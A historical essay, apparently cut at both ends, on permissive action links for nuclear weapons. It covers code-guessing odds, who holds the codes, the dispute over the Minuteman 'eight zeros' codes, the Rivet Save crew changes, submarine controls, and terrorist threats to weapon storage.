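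If a lock accepts *k* different codes of *n* digits and allows *m* different tries, the chance of guessing one of the codes is *mk*/10ⁿ. For one six-digit code and ten tries, that is 1 in 100,000. If any of six codes can unlock the weapon, as in category D, the chance rises to 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 17,000. Planners would probably accept this small added risk because having several codes lets them release weapons in groups.

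The more serious drawback is on the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. A weapon that shuts itself down after too many wrong tries must go back to the factory for reassembly, so it is lost for the duration of any war. Typing errors are unlikely to cause this. If a crew has a 1 percent chance of getting each digit wrong, it will mistype a twelve-digit code about once in nine entries, but ten independent failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion times. A wrong number from headquarters is a greater danger, because every try fails however carefully the crew types. A saboteur at the weapon can also enter wrong numbers on purpose. The limit that stops a thief makes this sabotage easier, so the two-person rule and the guards must prevent it.

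### Why the lock sits deep inside the weapon

These calculations matter only if a thief cannot bypass the lock. Bellovin concludes from the history of PALs that designers of access controls should find "the One True Mandatory Path" and block it. In a nuclear weapon, the lock must therefore interrupt something that every route to a detonation requires. Several published sources hint that the PAL controls one of the stronglinks, but Bellovin offers this only as a hypothesis.

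He also infers, from what the laboratories have published about safety devices, that the vital secret is not inside the lock, so an attacker who took the lock apart would not learn how to arm the weapon. The principle is sound for any lock an enemy may capture, because the designers have to assume that the enemy will eventually understand how it works.

The early locks did not fully meet this standard. Bellovin reports that bypassing them was difficult but possible, and that some had false markings to mislead people without the manual. Such markings might fool a thief who knew little about the weapon, but they would be much less useful against a trained technician or a government that had obtained the manual.

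Designers put the lock where nobody could reach it without disturbing the rest of the weapon, and they made the weapon react to the disturbance. One weapons designer said that bypassing a PAL should be like taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work in 1961 on a weapon that would become unusable if someone interfered with its PAL, and by 1964 they had shown the approach could work. In 1996 the Department of Defense described "active protection systems" that may detect tampering and disable critical parts of the warhead.

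These measures addressed the hardest of Wiesner's four aims, keeping a seized weapon unusable. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well they work. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a weapon with a category D or F lock without the code. Bellovin wrote more cautiously that bypassing category F "does not appear to be possible". Officials have claimed less. A Navy admiral told Congress in 1976 that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorized detonation, and the Department of Defense still wrote in its 1996 manual that they delayed one. No public test could settle the matter, because detailed results would reveal something about how to defeat the lock.

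### Who holds the number

Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the numbers. He called this a problem of communication and management that could be very simple or very complex, depending on the level chosen, the procedures for encoding the numbers, and whether different weapons had different numbers.

The level of command that holds the code determines whom the lock can stop. For an American bomb on an allied alert aircraft in 1963, if the American custodian at the airfield held the code, the lock could stop the pilot but not the custodian or anyone who forced the custodian to reveal it. If only the custodian's commander at another base held it, rebels who captured the airfield would not get the code, though the commander could still misuse it. If the code stayed at the main headquarters in Europe, the lock could stop that commander too. Each move up the chain of command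 adds people the lock can restrain, but it also adds a link that must survive an attack before anyone can use the bomb legitimately. A code that everyone at a site knows stops nobody there, which is the objection to the eight zeros reportedly set as the code for Minuteman missiles.

A second way to restrain code holders is to divide the work among them. *DDRS, Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee by William J. Howard*, from The President and the Bomb, summarizes a December 1964 briefing that covered a two-team process for managing PAL codes. Some early combination locks allowed two people to each know half the number, so that neither could open the weapon alone.

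Splitting a short code between two people protects less than it seems to. Someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has 100 possibilities left and could try them all in about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. Knowing half of a twelve-digit code still leaves a million possibilities. The longer codes of category F would therefore protect much better against a threat actor who holds one half of the code and wants to act without the other holder.

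According to Bellovin, air bases store PAL codes in encrypted form, and the people there cannot read them until they receive a key. He suggests that the message authorizing the use of the weapons could contain this key. The encrypted codes would then be close to the weapons before a war, while the key stayed at headquarters. A thief who stole the encrypted codes from the base would still lack the key, but a senior officer with access to both could read the codes.

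Codes also have to change, because people who know them move to other jobs and an old number may have leaked. Changing a code creates another risk if the technician who enters the new number can read it. Sandia designed its Code Management System, which went into operation for American weapons in Europe in November 2001, to remove that risk. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes equipment at headquarters and field bases that lets the weapons' custodians plan, store, change and track codes, and lock or unlock the weapons.

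The field equipment fits into a kit the size of a small suitcase, and the first delivery was enough for 50 kits. It includes a cryptographic processor that looks like a large metal laptop. Together with a modification to the B61 bomb, the system lets a team recode a weapon with the data encrypted from end to end. This keeps the code from anyone who intercepts the data in transit and from the technicians who recode the weapon, even those with authorized access to both the bomb and the equipment.

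The new system also served the "always" requirement. Over 30 to 40 years, the armed forces had accumulated several generations of code equipment for different weapons, and it had become difficult to maintain. The replacement had about 160,000 lines of software, not counting comments. The lock began as a switch and a four-digit number, but it had come to depend on this computer system to deliver the correct code to each weapon.

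Less is public about how the numbers originate. Bellovin suggested that someone might load a number into the PAL, or that the PAL might generate its own and send it to the right headquarters. Either way, the number has to travel between the weapon and a headquarters without anyone reading it, which led him to ask whether nuclear locks contributed to the invention of public-key cryptography.

### A disputed link with public-key cryptography

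In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The same mathematics lets a sender sign a message with a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, so the sender cannot plausibly deny having sent the message.

Histories usually credit public-key cryptography to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published the idea in 1976. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the National Security Agency (NSA) history center, Bomgardner also credits three British government cryptographers. They had developed it secretly by 1973, and Britain disclosed their work in 1997.

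Bellovin investigated a claim that the NSA had invented public-key cryptography even earlier, in the 1960s. At a 1993 gathering for the retirement of Gus Simmons, a Sandia cryptographer, the retired NSA official Jim Frazer said that Kennedy's order of June 1962 had been the basis for the invention. Simmons agreed, although minutes earlier he had said he learned of the technique from a magazine column. He may have known about it sooner and been unable to say so.

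A colleague of Bellovin's then obtained a redacted copy of Wiesner's memorandum. According to one unredacted sentence, the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops. Bellovin thought "deter" might refer to digital signatures, which would let investigators establish who had ordered a bomb's use. Peterson (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that Bellovin suspected this was "the crucial seed" of the NSA's invention, though the rest of the memorandum had yet to be released.

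A fuller text is now public, and it does not support his reading. The passages around the sentence discuss combination locks, arming plugs, the level of command that might hold the combinations, and the locks' effect on reliability. They do not mention signatures or tracing an order to its author, so "deter" probably has its ordinary meaning.

The NSA's records, as Bomgardner describes them, also suggest the claim is wrong. In October 1976 an NSA official wrote an internal memo on the damage done by Diffie and Hellman's publication, and traced their method to a secret British paper from 1974. Another part of the secretive agency could still have done earlier work, but the main evidence for that remains Frazer's recollection, which Simmons agreed with.

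Bellovin found no sign that permissive action links (PALs) used public-key cryptography or needed it. Their codes of six or twelve digits are far too short for any known public-key system. Long signatures would also have been impractical for some nuclear orders, since the slowest radio link to submerged submarines carried about one bit a minute. A 1,024-bit signature, for example, would take 17 hours to arrive. In the late 1980s engineers built a prototype PAL that used public-key cryptography, but the United States never deployed it.

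## American officers and launch crews

The coded switches on missiles in the United States came later than the locks on weapons in Europe and were meant for a different threat. In Europe, planners had worried about host countries and, as Bellovin notes, about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning a base. Neither danger was serious in Montana or North Dakota, where the people who could reach the missile controls were American officers whom the Air Force had screened, trained and armed.

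Three kinds of insider might launch missiles without an order: a disturbed officer acting alone, a launch crew acting together, and a senior commander. A code held elsewhere can stop the lone officer and the crew, but not a commander who has the code.

### Two officers and fifty missiles

The Minuteman missile made a rogue launch more dangerous than it had been with bombers. In the 1961 design, two officers in an underground launch center were responsible for ten unmanned silos, and orders from two centers would fire all 50 missiles in a squadron. In July 1961, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wrote to the Air Force about the missile's safety, and the Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive, to study it. Its findings are in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961).

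The committee thought the crews' behavior was the hardest thing to predict. The job needed responsible professional officers, yet their only task was to turn a switch on command and otherwise do nothing. Such officers might think the post was bad for their careers. Nobody knew how stable they would remain after long periods in a confined space.

The members also doubted the usual reasoning behind the two-person rule, which assumes that the two officers decide independently. If one officer in a thousand might try to launch without an order, both members of a crew would try only once in a million cases under that assumption. But two people who share a small room, a routine and the same alarming news may well influence each other. The committee observed that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts, and it suggested requiring more than two people when 50 missiles were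 at stake.

One person might also get around the requirement that two launch centers agree. Someone working in a silo during maintenance could reach the decoder, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, generate both orders alone. The committee wanted several guards to accompany every maintenance team, so that at least three people would have to conspire. It also wanted equipment that erased its codes when anyone opened it.

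Even the command for stopping a rogue crew had a flaw. If one launch center sent a launch order, another could send an order to inhibit it. The missiles then stayed primed until someone reset every silo, and until then one more launch order from a different center would launch them. The committee expected the other crews to be "quite trigger happy" by then, and warned that "a psychotic can now act effectively". It recommended an automatic reset after a short delay.

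The engineers also considered the smaller risk of a correct guess. The last check in the silo was a mechanical decoder with an 18-bit code, which has 262,144 possible values. The decoder could test roughly ten sequences a second, and the engineers estimated that random electrical signals reaching it would probably trigger a launch in about 15 hours. They proposed making the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong code, so that random signals would take about six months on average to trigger a launch.

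The committee also asked for a wall between the two officers, so that neither could coerce the other during a launch. Both officers wore .38-caliber revolvers on duty, according to the National Park Service's *Missileers*.

### The enable switch

The committee's main proposal was a separate "launch enable" system. Each missile would stay disabled until a crew received an order over the Air Force's main alert network and threw a second switch. In the safest version, one or two people would sit in a hardened room beside every silo and control a switch that could cut power to the missile's igniter and the silo door.

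The Air Force division developing Minuteman objected to the cost. Staffing 600 silos around the clock would have doubled the missile's operating cost over five years. The division also argued that people would relax other precautions once they had the extra switch. The committee dismissed this as a matter of procedure and training.

The committee then considered moving the switches farther from the silos. One officer next to a launch center could control ten missiles, or a wing commander could control 150. The committee chose a version that the Air Force could install in the first missiles, with the switches inside the launch centers. It acknowledged that the main weakness was having the enable switch in the same room as the launch officers.

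A separate switch protected well against accidents, because a stray signal on the launch cables could not fire a disabled missile. It protected much less against two officers who had decided to launch, because they could throw the switch themselves. The committee suggested further study of putting the enabling function at squadron or wing level, where the crew would not control it.

### A commander with the codes

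The committee did not examine anyone senior to the launch crews. The questions it left for others included what safety measures applied to the chain of command above them.

That question mattered because of people such as General Thomas Power. During the Cuban missile crisis, he ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which was in charge of the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. According to *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), Power was certain that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy. A general who had served under Power later said he used to worry that Power was not stable.

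The safeguards in the launch centers would not have stopped Power. A crew that received a correctly coded order from SAC headquarters would have had no reason to doubt it. Both officers would have turned their keys, and the other crews would have added their votes, all believing they were obeying the president. A coded lock could have stopped Power only if someone outside the command had kept the code, but Bellovin says that senior officers had access to the codes. Military headquarters still handle them. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force today, says that the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman.

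The Air Force knew that the public worried about rogue generals. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a psychotic Air Force general starts a nuclear war. The National Security Archive suggests that this film and the novel *Fail-Safe* may have prompted the Air Force to make its own film, *SAC Command Post*, about the president's control over nuclear weapons and the difficulty of an unauthorized bomber attack. For unknown reasons, the Air Force never used it publicly.

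### Eight zeros

In the summer of 1963, officials had still not decided whether to put PALs on Minuteman. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum of 10 August, required the decision to wait for a feasibility report.

In January 2004, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear command, asked McNamara about the locks. McNamara replied that he had personally made sure the missiles got them. Blair told him that SAC had installed the locks but set them all to zeros, and that every crew knew it. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" (Blair, 2004, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*). Blair, who had served in the early 1970s, recalled a checklist that required crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed in any other digit.

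The story drew wide attention in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the military added that enabling a missile and launching it are separate processes, and that the launch centers do not store the launch codes.

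Blair (2015) responded with documents, the first of which was a Minuteman technical manual as amended in June 1973. It described a "launch enable panel" with eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials turned by hand. Normally, all eight were to be set to zero. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the panel 45 degrees to the right, which made a "secure code" available for the enabling command. The wartime checklist included turning the switch but not entering a number.

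By March 1978, the manual described a new panel whose normal setting was a row of alternating Ps and 7s. The checklist also had a new step, 16A, in which a crew member inserted an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair found no mention of unlock codes in earlier versions of the manual, going back to 1962.

He also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which the command's historians finished in August 1978. They wrote that SAC had needed to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. A new panel would enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order.

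The manual alone would leave some doubt, because the normal setting was zeros but the wartime setting could have been different. The checklist removes most of that doubt. The SAC history is even stronger evidence, because SAC's historians had no reason in 1978 to invent a weakness in the command's missiles. Blair was right that until 1977 a crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles, which is the point that matters for security.

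The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. The manual referred to a secure code that the panel supplied when the crew turned the switch, and the SAC history referred to an enable code inside the launch center. That code may not have been eight zeros. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an enthusiast's history of launch equipment, describes a later system that needs both an unlock code from the launch order and a secure code in the panel. If the older panel worked similarly, the zeros were a blank setting that added nothing to the secret code already stored in the equipment. This reading reconciles the two sides, but it does not make the Air Force's answer candid. According to Blair, the document for Congress showed the later panel and presented the procedure for receiving a code as the practice of the 1970s, without mentioning that it began in 1977.

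As of August 1963, officials had not yet decided to install the locks, so the period Nextgov reported for the claim, 1962 to 1977, starts too early. Contrary to some popular accounts, the zeros also did not violate Kennedy's 1962 order, because it did not apply to missiles in the United States.

Bombers had a similar arrangement. According to Blair, crews who loaded an aircraft for alert set the PALs on its bombs to zero, but the coded switch in the cockpit took over their role.

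### Rivet Save

SAC changed the Minuteman panels under Rivet Save, a program to run the missile force with fewer officers. Nuclear Companion puts the reduction at a third of all crew members.

Until July 1977, the Air Force sent two crews to each launch site for a tour of up to 40 hours. The crews took turns underground in shifts of eight or twelve hours and slept in the building above. A former missile officer told the National Park Service that crews were not supposed to sleep below ground and that the changing shifts were exhausting. The Air Force then switched to a single crew that stayed underground for 24 hours, which meant letting one of the two officers sleep there.

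Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty for years and that the Air Force had ignored it. Once SAC made the practice official, one officer would be awake and effectively alone with the controls for hours at a time, and SAC could no longer claim that two alert people were always watching each other.

That officer would still have faced several obstacles. Each crew member put a personal padlock on the box that held the launch keys, and the two key switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. But a padlock offered little protection while its owner slept a few feet away. Bellovin had read that every launch officer worked out how to turn both keys alone, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling the spoon with a string.

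A second launch center would normally have had to vote as well, but the system has an exception for wartime, when only one center may be left. Blair writes that a single crew's vote will launch the whole squadron after a timer runs out, at least 30 minutes later, unless another surviving crew vetoes it. In peacetime the other four crews would have had half an hour to notice and respond, so a lone officer would probably have failed. With 50 missiles at stake, SAC did not accept the remaining risk and took the code out of the launch center. After that, even if an officer had defeated the padlock, the keys and the timer, the missiles would not have responded to the launch command.

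The lock also stopped two officers acting together from launching, which the two-person rule could not do. It was the first technical obstacle to that kind of launch, and it came 16 years after the Fletcher committee pointed out that the enable switch was in the wrong room.

The Air Force division that opposed putting people at the silos in 1961 had correctly predicted that an extra safeguard would lead people to relax the existing ones. In 1977 SAC installed the lock so that it could relax the two-person rule. The change was probably still worthwhile, because exhaustion also made crew members poor guards, and the rule could not have stopped a crew whose members were acting together. The Air Force has kept the arrangement. In 2018 the Department of Defense described crews whose members rested in turn, with at least one always awake.

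Other accounts give Blair more credit. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he wrote to the service and then worked through members of Congress, arguing that terrorists might seize a launch center and that working locks would stop them. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer made the case in an article on nuclear terrorism. His 2004 essay mentions that article and then immediately describes the activation of the locks in 1977. Bellovin writes that Blair "blew the whistle to Congress" and that real codes followed.

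The evidence for Rivet Save is stronger, though the timing is suggestive. SAC's historians wrote that the new panels were needed to prevent an unauthorized launch while one crew member slept. The Park Service independently dates the new shifts to July 1977. Rainbow Arc of Fire (2012), a former missile officer's blog, recounts the same sequence at Minot in North Dakota, where the Air Force let officers leave early to save money and then allowed one member of each remaining crew to sleep. Blair himself gave this explanation in 2015. SAC would also have had to plan and build the panels well before 1977, so the 1977 article can hardly have started the program. Blair's earlier letters may have made officials more willing to pay for the locks, and a code that stops a crew also stops terrorists who capture the crew's controls. But no document quoted on either side shows that concern about terrorism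 was the reason for the decision.

SAC therefore accepted a working lock when it benefited from one. Overseas commanders had similarly come to accept PALs because they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

### Why the military resisted

SAC objected to locks mainly because they might prevent a launch the president had ordered. Blair explains the zeros by saying that the command worried far less about unauthorized launches than about safeguards interfering with wartime orders. SAC's missiles stood in fixed silos that Soviet warheads could destroy. The 1961 design called for launch within two minutes of an order, and any additional step used up some of that time.

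The Fletcher committee had compared several designs and found that its own enable system was the slowest, since crews had to open a safe and set switches before launching, but it did not consider the delay serious. Later experience supports that judgment. Blair wrote in 2014, decades after crews began entering codes, that the land-based missiles could still be launched within two minutes.

Lost communications were a more substantial worry. According to Blair, secret American studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders. SAC kept a general in the air at all times, aboard the Looking Glass command aircraft, to take over if its ground headquarters were lost. Blair, who served in that unit in the early 1970s, says nobody had much confidence that the aircraft would survive or that its radios could reach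 the whole force.

Wiesner had already given the basic reply in 1962, when he told Kennedy that a headquarters able to send an order could send a number with it. A Minuteman crew that received no message had no authority to launch, so a lock only removed an ability the crew was forbidden to use. This answer is convincing as long as the code and the order travel together, but weaker if a surviving commander can reach the crews without having the code. SAC could solve that problem by giving the code to the general in the aircraft, though one more person would then hold it.

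The committee's enable switch had avoided the problem differently. It was "fail-enabled", so missiles that lost their own launch center would still respond to a launch order from another one, although the surviving center could no longer hold those missiles back individually. SAC could not have given the unlock code the same fallback without defeating its purpose, because a rogue crew might then have opened the lock by cutting a cable.

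Resentment of civilians also played a part. Bellovin writes that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them. They misread the order, which had begun with worries about Europe, although Kennedy did choose to lock American units' weapons as well. Dislike of Kennedy explains the resistance of 1962 better than it explains the all-zero codes of 1973, ten years after his death, whereas fear of a failed launch fits the whole period.

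A force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles needed 100 launch centers, with 200 officers on duty at any moment and many more in rotation. However carefully the Air Force chose these officers, a few were likely to become seriously disturbed over the years, so locks could be justified without distrusting officers in general. The Fletcher committee proposed that the Air Force adopt any measure that made the missiles safer without making them less usable. It admitted that nobody had worked out the right balance for measures that made them safer but less usable.

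### Submarines

The Navy resisted PALs for about 20 years longer, and its weapons had no active PALs at sea. It had stronger reasons than SAC. Nobody was likely to capture a submerged submarine, no foreign troops had custody of its missiles, and messages reached it slowly and unreliably.

The Navy's main concern was that an attack might silence the transmitters and leave the country's most survivable weapons locked. The length of the code was a lesser problem. A twelve-digit number contains about 40 bits of information, which would take 40 minutes to arrive over the slowest radio link, at one bit a minute. But the Navy's faster low-frequency radio worked at the speed of a slow teletype and could have sent it in seconds. Submarines also had more time, since Blair puts their launch time at twelve minutes.

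The Navy relied on many people, rather than a code, to prevent an unauthorized launch. A launch required several different keys, announcements over the ship's loudspeakers and the work of most of the crew. A disturbed officer could not launch the missiles alone, and a small group of conspirators would have had to deceive or overpower everyone else. This came closer than the Minuteman system to the Fletcher committee's advice to require more than two people.

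A large crew offers less protection when its members believe a false order. If a captain had falsely announced that a launch order had arrived, his rank and the crew's training would have favored obedience, and most of the crew could not have checked. An outsider who could imitate the Navy's transmitters might have deceived the captain as well. Blair reports that a secret Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found a way for hackers to take over the main radio station that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that came without warning. It could accept the delay because its submarines were hidden. The Air Force did not make the same change for Minuteman crews, whose missiles might be destroyed while they waited.

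In 1997 the Navy was planning to add use controls to its ballistic missile submarines, and it has since installed a coded system that appears to resemble the switches on bombers and silo-based missiles. The system made it harder for a captain and crew to launch on their own, but it also made the submarine dependent on a code from outside.

Britain, whose submarines also carry Trident missiles, still relies on its officers and does not require a code from shore. Rear Admiral John Gower's 2019 report for the Institute for Security and Technology emphasizes a different problem, getting the prime minister's order to the submarine. He describes multiple transmission routes, radio frequencies and backup systems intended to keep that link continuously available.

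Relying on officers suits a small force with few crews to select and supervise, and it ensures that an attack on London cannot leave the missiles locked. But it gives the government no technical protection against a captain and crew who decide to launch. In another report for the institute, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually hands over the ability to use its weapons, whatever its rules about authority, and that states differ only in when they do it. A British crew has that ability from the start of its patrol, whereas since 1977 a Minuteman crew has gained it only when the launch message arrives.

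## Terrorists, thieves and states that seize a weapon

A Minuteman crew trying to launch without an order would have had to act at its post, using the equipment in the launch center, before anyone stopped it. Someone who seizes a weapon and carries it away can take it to a workshop, bring in tools and specialists, and work on the lock until it fails or the pursuers arrive. No superior can order a thief to stop, and screening and the two-person rule do not apply to outsiders.

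A thief also lacks much of what a soldier has, including training, manuals and an aircraft or missile to deliver the weapon. Terrorists could hide the weapon in a truck instead, but on many designs they would then have to defeat both the lock and the sensor that detects the motions of flight.

Wiesner told Kennedy in 1962 that the available locks could not fully prevent the use of a seized weapon. Kennedy therefore also ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced locks urgently, according to the White House papers. Officials then worried mainly about soldiers seizing weapons. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum from the Berlin crisis of 1961, summarized a report that found that weapons held by American forces were adequately protected against seizure but recommended stronger custody of those meant for allied units. In the 1970s, officials also began to worry about small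 groups of terrorists.

### Munich and Giessen

In September 1972 the Palestinian group Black September took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and eleven Israelis died. Less than three months later, Britain's Ministry of Defence completed a secret report on the security of its nuclear weapons. *Shoot to kill, Britain's answer to massacre at Munich* (Milmo, 2009) describes the file, which the government released in heavily redacted form. Officials feared that a group as strong as the Munich attackers, armed with automatic weapons and grenades, might raid an airbase or ambush a convoy carrying warheads between bases.

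The ministry believed that a well-trained group could arm a stolen weapon "within a small number of hours". It authorized a recapture force, led by the SAS, a special forces regiment, to fire on the hijackers even if this endangered hostages. A senior official wrote in March 1973 that hostages had a lower value when a nuclear device was involved because "time is of the essence". Britain later extended the rules to American forces based there.

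Milmo does not report how officials made their estimate or which weapons it covered. But the estimate explains why the rules were so harsh. If a weapon would stay safe for only a few hours, the recapture force could not wait for negotiators. A lock that held for a week would have given commanders more choices.

The officials also considered the danger that terrorists could pack conventional explosives around a stolen weapon and scatter its plutonium, which no lock could prevent. The ministry expected deaths and serious illness from the contamination, and cleanup costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

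In January 1977, the Baader-Meinhof Gang, a left-wing terrorist group, attacked an American nuclear weapons site at Giessen in West Germany, according to *When Terrorists were West Germans* (Krepon, 2010). The attackers planned to blow up a fuel tank outside the base as a diversion and then break into the storage vaults. They misread the gauge and thought the nearly empty tank was almost full, so their charge pierced it above the fuel and caused no fire. They still got through the base's perimeter, but stopped short of the weapons storage area after an exchange of gunfire.

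Krepon heard the story from Bill Burns, who he says commanded the base. Burns later directed the American arms control agency. The account rests on one person's memory, so its details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, the attackers' mistake and the guards kept them from the weapons, and the locks were never tested.

Congress had reason to doubt how many weapons had locks. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973) records a closed hearing in May 1973 at which Senator Stuart Symington asked whether the PALs were locked on weapons in transit. He said officials had told the committee a couple of years earlier that PALs were in use all over the world, and that this had turned out to be false. Censors removed the answer from the published record.

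The Defense Department's witness, Carl Walske, said that guards traveled with the weapons and could call for reinforcements. Before weapons moved by land, vehicles with radios checked the route. He also said that in 1972 the screening program for people with access to nuclear weapons covered 119,492 people and disqualified 3,647, including 748 for drug abuse. Some of those disqualified might have been open to bribery or blackmail by a thief seeking inside help, though they were not necessarily disloyal.

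### Blair and Brewer's warning

By the mid-1970s, most research on nuclear terrorism dealt with the theft of uranium or plutonium to make a homemade bomb. Blair and Brewer argued in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* (1977) that this focus was too narrow. They found no public research on terrorists stealing complete weapons, and almost no sign that anyone had considered whether outsiders might fire weapons from their existing positions. They thought policy should prevent terrorists from acquiring "a real or apparent nuclear weapon capability".

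Blair and Brewer traced the neglect of weapon theft to several developments. In the 1960s the Defense Department assured the public that its safeguards were highly reliable. Then, in 1965, a fuel plant in Pennsylvania could not account for more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade material. Investigators concluded that the plant had probably thrown it out as scrap, but the loss drew officials' attention to civilian plants. Nuclear power was also spreading quickly, and one study had counted seven times as many terrorist incidents in 1969–1973 as in the previous five years. A 1975 article that Blair and Brewer quoted called stealing a complete weapon the least likely route for terrorists, partly because the weapons reportedly had sophisticated locks. Confidence in the locks had become a reason not to study weapon theft, although Symington had already learned that some weapons had no locks.

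Blair and Brewer included the word "apparent" because terrorists may gain more from threatening to use a nuclear weapon than from using it. A group that hopes to win concessions or take power would not want to destroy the society it hopes to rule. If the authorities cannot rule out that the group has a working weapon, they may feel compelled to give in. A government that secretly sponsors terrorists might have more to gain from a real explosion, for example by weakening a rival's armed forces. It could also supply the money and expertise that terrorist groups usually lack.

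A PAL can prevent thieves from detonating a stolen bomb. It can also weaken a bluff that they will detonate it, but only if the authorities trust the lock. Officials who know that the bomb has a modern PAL can resist the thieves' demands for longer than officials who are unsure whether it has one.

Blair and Brewer's main evidence came from the Minuteman force, which many people regarded as the best-protected part of the arsenal. They reported that the Air Force had recently let thousands of people a year visit working launch centers without security clearances. Visitors gave a name and a Social Security number, which the Air Force usually did not check. A party could fill the launch center, which held about eight people, and no known rule prevented groups from visiting several centers in the same squadron at once. The launch instructions were unclassified. The two crew members were responsible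 for controlling their guests, which Blair and Brewer compared to relying on a flight crew to stop hijackers without airport security. Reinforcements might have taken hours to arrive.

Terrorists who seized two launch control centers would have had enough votes to launch, and the other three crews in the squadron could not have canceled their command. The centers also held the launch keys and the lock combinations for the missile silos. With those combinations, accomplices might have tried to steal warheads.

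Blair, a former launch officer, knew the procedures well, but the article cited no documents for its account of the visits. The Air Force told the authors it had taken appropriate action but did not say what it had done. The authors warned readers not to assume that the weaknesses remained. Seizing two centers at once would have been difficult because the attackers would have had to overpower armed officers in both. The evidence shows that outsiders could get close to the controls, but not that any group was planning to use them.

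Blair and Brewer put PALs first among their recommendations, ahead of stricter screening and an end to visits. The unlock code of 1977 gave Minuteman this protection. Blair and Brewer acknowledged that a PAL would not make a launch center harder to seize or a warhead harder to steal. They also warned that better protection for one target might lead terrorists to choose another.

### Making a stolen weapon useless

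Command disable lets guards make a weapon unusable without exploding it. The Department of Defense describes the feature as disabling critical components of the warhead. After that, even a thief who has the correct code cannot make the weapon work.

However, command disable works only if the guards realize that they are about to lose the weapon and can still reach the control. A surprise attack may leave them no time. They may also hesitate, because acting on a false alarm would deprive their side of a working weapon, perhaps at the start of a war. A disloyal guard could use the feature for sabotage.

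Active protection detects tampering and disables critical components without a guard's decision, so it can still work after the guards are dead or the weapon is far away. It prevents a thief from getting around the lock by taking the weapon apart, just as a limit on tries prevents endless guessing. It also stays with the weapon, unlike the self-destruct safes planned in 1962, which protected only the arming plugs.

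A fault or clumsy maintenance could set off the anti-tamper system. Designers have to make it sensitive enough to detect a skilled attacker but not so sensitive that it ruins weapons during ordinary handling. The public does not know how well they have managed this.

Neither feature removes the nuclear material. A terrorist with a disabled bomb could still scatter its plutonium, and a government with a weapons laboratory might recover the material for a new bomb. To prevent either, guards have to keep anyone from taking the weapon.

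### Vaults and removals

Stronger storage delays an attacker while the guards still know where the weapon is, so an hour's delay at a vault is more useful than an hour's delay from the weapon's own lock after a theft.

The United States later built vaults into the floors of hardened aircraft shelters at its European bases. Each vault stores a few bombs below where crews would load them onto an aircraft. Crews therefore do not have to drive the bombs across the base from a separate storage area in a crisis, which reduces the opportunities for the kind of ambush that worried British officials. But a vault protects a bomb only while the bomb is inside, and a host country's army could eventually break in.

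Removing the weapons protects them even against that threat. In July 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American nuclear weapons, came close to war. The United States removed weapons from exposed positions in both countries, including bombs on alert aircraft.

A code could have kept either army from using a captured bomb, but not from capturing one and bargaining with it. Removing the weapons prevented both, and it worked equally well for those that still had no PAL. But it also meant giving up the readiness the weapons were there to provide. A government that relies on removal has to act while roads and airspace are still open, and the closure of Incirlik's airspace in 2016 showed that they may not be.

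The Soviet military took the same precaution on a much larger scale. A former commander of its missile forces, interviewed for *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), said it began secretly withdrawing tactical (shorter-range) weapons from Eastern Europe, the Baltics, Central Asia and the Caucasus in the late 1980s. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands remained in Ukraine and Belarus.

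### Ukraine's weapons without codes

Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons. The weapons were already on Ukrainian territory, so Ukraine did not have to raid a base or hide them as a thief would. They were among hundreds of thousands of former Soviet troops whom Ukraine was trying to turn into a national army.

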